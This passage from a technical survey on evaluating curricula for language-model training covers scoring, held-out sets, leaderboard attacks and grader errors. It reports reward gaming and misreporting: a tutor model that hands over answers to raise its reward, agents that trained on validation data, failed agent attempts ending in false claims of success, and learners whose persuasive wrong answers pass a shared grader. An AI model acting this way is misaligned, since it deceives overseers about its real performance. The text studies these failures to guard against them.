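Scoring tasks one at a time has a further cost, which Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, work out for a single training step. Suppose one group of learners each take a step on a different task, and another learner takes one step along the average ḡ of all the tasks' gradients. To first order, the average improvement of the separate learners equals the improvement of the joint one. The second-order terms differ:

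average loss after separate steps − loss after the joint step ≈ ½η² × average of (gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀH(gᵢ − ḡ)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reference loss, which describes its curvature. The difference is at most ½βη²σ², where β is the largest curvature and σ² is the average squared distance of the gradients from their mean.

For example, let the reference loss be −x + 5y², with the learner at x = y = 0. One task moves it to (0.2, 0.2) and another to (0.2, −0.2). Either move alone leaves the loss unchanged at −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so both tasks appear worthless. Their average move is to (0.2, 0), which lowers the loss to −0.2 because the y components cancel, as unrelated marking errors do across a large batch.

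If the loss does not curve downwards in any direction, as in this example, scoring tasks separately can undervalue a varied set but never overvalue it. A purely first-order score ignores curvature, so a generator rewarded with it would earn the most by repeating its best-aligned task, even though a varied set might teach the learner more.

Jiao and Xiong tested this by building groups of examples with nearly equal average single scores. The groups' true values, measured by training on each whole group, varied far more. With groups of 128 examples, choosing by group value gave an average of 35.2 per cent on six reasoning and coding benchmarks, compared with 33.5 for choosing by single scores and 34.2 at random. Because they deliberately made the single scores uninformative, the experiment shows that such scores can fail to reflect a group's value, but it doesn't measure how often this happens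 in practice.

SOAR's reward for sets of 64 does include these interactions, but it doesn't show which problems helped. A compromise worth trying would be to score single tasks by their gradients and train on whole sets only where those scores are least reliable. Jiao and Xiong show that this can work for selecting data. When they measured true values only for the 20 per cent of groups with the most varied gradients, they found 75 per cent of the best groups, compared with 20 per cent when they chose the groups at random.

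### Telling instead of teaching

Even an accurately measured gain may come from the wrong kind of help. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) studies this in tutoring, where a tutor model talks a simulated student through a mathematics problem and earns a reward for the student's improvement. In an earlier method, the student then solved the same problem with the conversation still visible, so the tutor could raise its reward by giving the answer.

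Macina and colleagues changed the test. The student, a Llama model whose parameters stay fixed, attempts a new variant of the problem and can see only its own side of the conversation. If its solve rate improves, the learning gain is

(solve rate after − solve rate before)/(1 − solve rate before)

so an improvement from 20 to 40 per cent counts as 0.25. The tutor earns this gain, with a discount for long replies, only if a judge model finds that everything it said was correct and that it did not hand over the solution.

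With these two conditions, a 4-billion-parameter tutor gave away the solution in 31 per cent of conversations and achieved a learning gain of 0.25. Without them, it gave away the solution in 61 per cent and achieved a gain of 0.23. The new test removed the advantage of giving the answer but did not penalize it, so training did not eliminate the behaviour. The simulated student improved about equally whether it worked out a solution or copied one into its own notes.

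A separate scoring model, however, rated the tutor's replies above those of human teachers 78 per cent of the time with the two conditions and 65 per cent of the time without them. The comparison used one run and one size of tutor, so the exact figures could easily change.

The choice of simulated student also matters. In *StudentSim* (2026), a chess tutor trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student scored 71.6 on accuracy, compared with 75.7 for the same tutor without reinforcement learning, and made more severe factual errors. A simulator trained to behave like real students produced a better tutor. A task generator rewarded for a stand-in learner's progress could fail in the same way if the stand-in improves from tasks that would not help the actual learner.

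Short trials also bias the reward toward exercises that help quickly. Tutors trained by Macina and colleagues stopped assigning independent work because the reward depended on a single conversation, and the benefits of that work would appear only afterward. SOAR measures progress after ten gradient steps, so it too will undervalue exercises that pay off only after longer practice.

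## Held-out sets and how they lose their value

A progress reward ties a task generator to real tasks, but only to a sample of them. If T(θ) is the learner's accuracy on all real tasks and T̂(θ) its accuracy on the sample, then

T̂(θ) = T(θ) + e(θ)

where the error e depends on which tasks happen to be in the sample. For a model that developers chose without using the sample, this error averages zero. Once training raises T̂, however, a gain in e earns the same reward as a gain in T, and the sample of real tasks has become another proxy.

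### The best of many equal candidates

The simplest way to optimise on a sample is to test several models and keep the best. Suppose 100 candidate curricula each produce a learner that would solve exactly half of all real tasks, and each learner attempts 64 of them. The standard error of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5/64), or 6.25 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring candidate therefore appears to solve about 66 per cent of tasks, 16 points above its true rate. Its expected score on 64 fresh tasks would still be 50 per cent.

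The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 24 points with 10,000. A larger sample of tasks helps more. With 100 candidates and 1,000 tasks, the inflation is 4 points. Similarity between candidates also reduces it. If their results on the same 64 tasks have a correlation of 0.75, the inflation falls from 16 points to 8. Successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run may well be that similar.

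Choosing the top scorer is still sensible when the candidates differ in true accuracy, but it is a mistake to report its score as its accuracy. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the top scorer of 100 appears to be 17 points above the average but is really about 3 points above it. Sampling error is close to normal, so this is the mild case described earlier, in which selection improves the target by less than it improves the proxy.

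### Why three sets

The set that supplies the generator's reward cannot also be used to choose a checkpoint. Training directly raises the score on that set, so the score can keep rising after T has stopped rising, and the last checkpoint may look best only because it fits the set most closely. Choosing a checkpoint requires a second set that has no influence on training.

Scores on this selection set are fair for comparing checkpoints, since each is equally likely to get lucky, but the winner's score is too high because choosing the highest score favours lucky checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, 500 tasks and 50% accuracy, the inflation can reach 4 percentage points. An unbiased estimate requires a third set that nobody uses until the choice is final. If developers make changes in response to the result and test on that set again, it becomes another selection set.

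SOAR computed its reward on one half of the hard problems and reported results on the other half. Two sets are enough as long as nobody uses the second to choose between runs or settings.

When real tasks are scarce, splitting them makes the final test less precise. Dividing 600 tasks into three equal sets leaves 200 for the final test, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points either way. Reducing that margin to 2 points would require about 2,400 tasks in the final test.

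Splitting the data three ways can considerably change the conclusion. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, automatically rewrote the instructions for a language model that judges whether an AI agent has completed a customer-service task. They used one set of recorded attempts to improve the instructions, a second to select the best version and a third, with different tasks, for the final test. On the second set, the judge's agreement with the true outcomes rose from 65.4 to 76.9 per cent. On the third, it differed from a standard judge on only three attempts. All three differences favoured the new instructions, but if the two judges were equally good, three differences would all favour the same judge a quarter of the time.

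### What repeated scores reveal

Picking the best from a fixed list is less harmful than choosing each new model in the light of earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker has to guess n hidden yes-or-no labels and knows nothing about them:

1. Submit k random lists of answers and see the score of each.
2. Keep the lists that scored above one half.
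3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With n = 4,000 labels and k = 1,000 random lists, the vote scores about 61 per cent, compared with about 52.6 per cent for the luckiest single list. On any other questions, the vote is right half the time. The inflation from voting grows like √(k/n), whereas the inflation from picking one list grows only like √((log k)/n).

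Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect without any intent to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to a yes-or-no label. They simulated an analyst who kept variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both a training set and a held-out set, then combined the 500 strongest into one predictor. The predictor scored over 63 per cent on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50 per cent. The held-out set had 10,000 examples, far more than most curricula can reserve.

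A generator with a progress reward is in a similar position to the attacker. It never sees the real tasks, but it receives a score for every set of exercises it writes, and each gradient step combines many of these scores.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's defence is to release less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a model clearly beats the previous best. It uses losses, such as the share of wrong answers, so lower is better:

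1. Choose a step size η and set the best loss R to infinity.
2. When a new model arrives, compute its loss on the hidden set.
3. If this loss is below R − η, set R to the new loss, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise leave R unchanged.
4. Announce R.

A developer sees the same number whether their model is slightly better, slightly worse or much worse than the previous best. They would therefore learn almost nothing from the random lists in the attack.

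The guarantee comes from counting what the developer could have seen. R lies between 0 and 1 after the first announcement and falls by roughly η or more each time it changes, so it can change only about 1/η times. To describe all the feedback from t submissions, it is enough to list when R changed and to what. There are at most about exp[(1/η + 2) log(4t/η)] such lists. Each leads a given developer to one particular next model, so this is also a limit on how many different models the developer could ever submit. One can then treat those models as a list fixed in advance and apply a standard bound on sampling error to all of them. The probability that R differs from the true loss of the best model so far by more than ε + η is at most

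exp[1 + (1/η + 2) log(4t/η) − 2ε²n]

The resulting error grows only with the cube root of log t, but the guarantee is weak for small test sets. For 1,000 submissions and 95 per cent confidence, the best choice of η guarantees an error of at most 22 points with 4,000 test questions and at most 7.5 points with 100,000.

The Ladder did much better than this in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on 4,000 labels, where its error was no larger than expected from the luckiest of the random lists. They used a version that sets its own step size, reporting an improvement only when a new model beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Suppose a new checkpoint solves 35 questions out of 500 that the old one failed, and fails 25 that the old one solved. The gain is 2 points and the standard error of the difference is about 1.5, so the Ladder would report the improvement.

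Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, answers an analyst's requests for a model's accuracy. It first checks whether the model's accuracy on the training set and the hidden set differs by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, after adding random noise. If so, it returns the training accuracy, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If not, it returns the hidden accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The algorithm stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, provided that few of them draw on the budget. In the experiment with random variables, it kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth. It also let the analyst find a good predictor when 20 of the variables were informative.

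Later work found limits to the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a weakness that leads to severe overfitting when the hidden set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that if one participant holds several accounts, the amount of data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This applies to training too, since ten runs that each have their own Ladder but share one set of real tasks are in effect ten accounts.

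For a curriculum, the Ladder suits the selection set better than the reward set. Someone choosing a checkpoint only has to know whether it is clearly better than the last good one. A generator learns from differences in reward between sets of exercises, and if the Ladder hid those differences, the generator would have almost nothing to learn from.

### How much harm reuse has done

Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets for years without such protection, and the damage has been smaller than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two photograph collections on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images and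 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images.

Later models had smaller drops than earlier ones. If reuse had caused these drops, they should have been larger for later models, whose designers had tuned them on the old images for longer. A gain of one point on the old test corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

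Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, provides a second test. Contestants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a contest, while separate data determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings across many contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. One exception was a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, in which a team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one.

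Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people who respond only to clear improvements are imitating the Ladder without knowing it. This may no longer hold for language models, whose developers look at many scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards with several criteria that users can weight as they like. One model may have the best average while another is best on a single task. With many criteria, a large share of submissions can be best by some weighting, and each reveals something about the hidden set.

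With a fixed number of criteria, the test set provably has to grow only in proportion to log k as the number of submissions k increases. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test set has to grow in proportion to √k. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions therefore requires a test set twice as large in the first case and ten times as large in the second.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Each submission chose at random, prompt by prompt, which of two existing models should answer, and a final submission combined the successful ones by majority vote. When the attackers got feedback only on new records in the overall average, the final submission falsely took first place in 49 per cent of trials on average, beating the original models on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. When they also saw the results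 of any submission that no earlier one beat on every task, the share rose to 95 per cent. Therefore, reporting solve rates separately for each kind of task, which guards against changes in the mix of tasks, makes a held-out set lose its value faster. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem.

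The first evidence on AI research agents, which could submit thousands of models, is reassuring. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts each. The agents saw their scores on a validation set but not the set itself. On all eight datasets, scores on a separate hidden set rose almost in step with the validation scores. Telling the agents only whether each attempt beat the previous best, a one-bit version of the Ladder, produced results at least as good.

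Bertran and colleagues suggest that good training methods are simple to describe, and so can contain little information about a particular test set. To test this, they summarised each improvement in at most 32 tokens and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had no access to the validation set. The fresh agent matched the original result to within 5 per cent in 38 of 41 cases. They then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on hidden data, often because agents had trained on the validation examples. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a summary of up to 128 tokens, but neither could 6 of the other 64.

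These findings apply more readily to choosing settings and checkpoints than to training a generator, because a generator's parameters cannot be described briefly and thousands of rewards can shape them. The held-out sets were also large. With one-bit feedback, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, 5,000 validation examples guarantee that the seventh record score is within 4.7 points of the model's true accuracy. By the same formula, 64 examples guarantee only that it is within 42 points.

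Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the harm from deliberately tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language tasks, choosing the best of 30 settings on either a validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated accuracy on all five, but often by less than the variation between random splits of the data. When every model was tuned the same way, the rankings barely changed.

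When developers compare curricula on a held-out set, it is important that they select from the same number of checkpoints for each. Suppose the checkpoints from two curricula all have a true accuracy of 50 per cent, and developers test them on 500 tasks. If they report the best of 200 checkpoints for the first curriculum and the best of five for the second, the first will appear about 3.5 points better on average, assuming the checkpoints' errors are independent.

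Bertran and colleagues point out that even if nobody reuses a test set, a language model may have memorised test material from its original training data, in which case limits on feedback do not help. A generator could then write out the test questions as exercises, so the safest test tasks are real ones that appeared after the model's training data ended.

### Holding out requirements

The held-out tasks discussed so far use the same kind of scoring as the training tasks. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training on some requirements and testing on others, so that the scoring rules and pass marks are held out too. They call the framework Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of generalisation. For a coding assistant, one requirement might be that at most 5 per cent of its programs fail on unusual inputs, and another that at most 1 per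 cent delete files without permission.

Let rₜ be the model's true average loss on requirement t, and τₜ the highest acceptable loss. The violation is

(rₜ − τₜ)² if rₜ is above τₜ, and 0 otherwise

so doing better than one pass mark cannot make up for missing another. The *misalignment gap* is the average violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the requirements used in training. A large positive gap means that success in training overstates how well the model meets the requirements in general. A small gap is good news only if the training violations are small too, because a model that fails everywhere equally has a gap of zero.

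To estimate the gap, draw N new requirements, test the model on k fresh examples of each, and average the violations. Then do the same for N random draws from the training requirements, again with fresh examples, and subtract. Theorem 1 states that the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8 log(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, N is 8 × 4.382/0.01, or 3,506 after rounding up, and k is 10. The test therefore needs 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Half of the allowed error comes from the random draw of requirements, which contributes √(log(4/δ)/(2N)) = 0.025 to each of the two averages. The other half comes from using only ten examples per requirement, because chance results above a pass mark count as violations and chance results below it do not cancel them. This adds at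 most 1/(4k) = 0.025 to each average.

An error of 0.1 is large on this scale. A model that misses every pass mark by 30 percentage points has an average violation of only 0.09, which the test could not reliably distinguish from zero. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 351,000 requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator for which the number of examples grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is the error. With the constants in their proof, however, it would need about 4 million examples for an error of 0.1, so it saves examples only for much smaller errors.

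Their pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples, 2,100 in total. The tester draws 60 requirements, tests the model on 35 examples of each, and accepts it only if it passes all 60. A model that really misses more than a tenth of all requirements by more than 10 points has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted. However, the test will often fail a good model by chance if its true losses are close to the pass marks.

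All these guarantees assume that the model was fixed before the test and that the requirements are independent draws from a chosen distribution. If developers use the result to pick or change a model, they need fresh requirements to test it again, as with any held-out set. If a language model writes the requirements and adapts them to the learner's weaknesses, they are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution. The theorems also don't guarantee that the distribution represents what people want. If 3,506 requirements are variations on 50 ideas, the test may measure those ideas accurately and still miss every other problem.

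### Failures hidden in an average

A held-out set can be large and untouched and still miss a serious failure, if developers look only at its average. Bora's humanoid robot, which advanced through its leg-lifting curriculum while keeping both feet on the ground, is a clear case. Suppose one of J joints misses its position by m during a fraction f of the motion, and no other error exceeds a. The average error is then at most

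fm/J + a

With ten joints and f = 0.3, the hip's error of about 1.03 radians adds only 0.03 to the average. Even if all the other errors were 0.04 radians, the rule's threshold of 0.25 would have allowed a hip error of 7 radians, which is more than a full turn. No physically possible hip error could therefore have stopped the curriculum on its own.

Bora proposes checking the largest error among the joints that are supposed to move, and testing directly that the lifted foot reaches a minimum height and carries almost no weight. Checking for falls was no use, because a robot with both feet on the ground rarely falls. He also recommends counting how often a rule stops the learner from advancing, because a rule that has never done so has provided no information about whether the learner has the skill.

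The same arithmetic applies to held-out questions. If 30 questions in a set of 1,000 are about geometry, a fall in the geometry score from 60 per cent to zero lowers the average by 1.8 points, about as much as chance alone could. In the experiments with leaking filters, an average over several kinds of task likewise hid the early stages of collapse. Setting a minimum score for each important kind of task before the test would catch such failures, and the result would still reveal only whether the model passed.

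Testing more cases does not remove an error built into the test. In Bora's tests on simulated robots, a gentle push from one side toppled 88 per cent of them, while a push four times as fast toppled only 50 per cent. All the robots had started together, so each push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. Testing more robots would have made the figures more precise without correcting this error. Once the pushes came at random times, faster pushes toppled more robots, as expected.

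### When the training grader marks the test

The most important error of this kind is to mark a held-out test with the grader used in training. In the notation of the first section, such a test measures the average of the reward r over real tasks, while the target is the average of the correct judgement u. The test can show that the training tasks were the wrong ones, but it cannot detect errors in the marking. Suppose training has taught a learner to give right answers to 40 per cent of questions and persuasive wrong answers to another 30 per cent. If the grader accepts both, the learner scores 70 per cent on unseen questions, although only 40 per cent of its answers are right.

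Graders make such mistakes even when no model has been trained against them. In Quinn and colleagues' final test, the standard judge had a false-pass rate of 17.3 per cent, often because a failed attempt ended with a fluent claim of success. The rewritten instructions reduced the rate to 11.5 per cent.

Training can make these mistakes more common, because a wrong answer that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a right one. Varied tasks may protect a curriculum against narrow templates, but not against a flaw in a grader that all the tasks share. If a curriculum has 1,000 equally common kinds of task instead of ten, a trick that works on only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice, but a trick that exploits the shared grader gets as much as before.

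The final test should therefore use a different grader, such as a proof checker, a fuller set of program tests or human experts. If experts are too expensive for the whole test, they can check a random sample of the answers that the training grader accepted. If they find no mistakes in 200 answers, the true rate of wrongly accepted answers is below about 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. As with the tasks, this holds only if the experts' verdicts were not used in training or selection.
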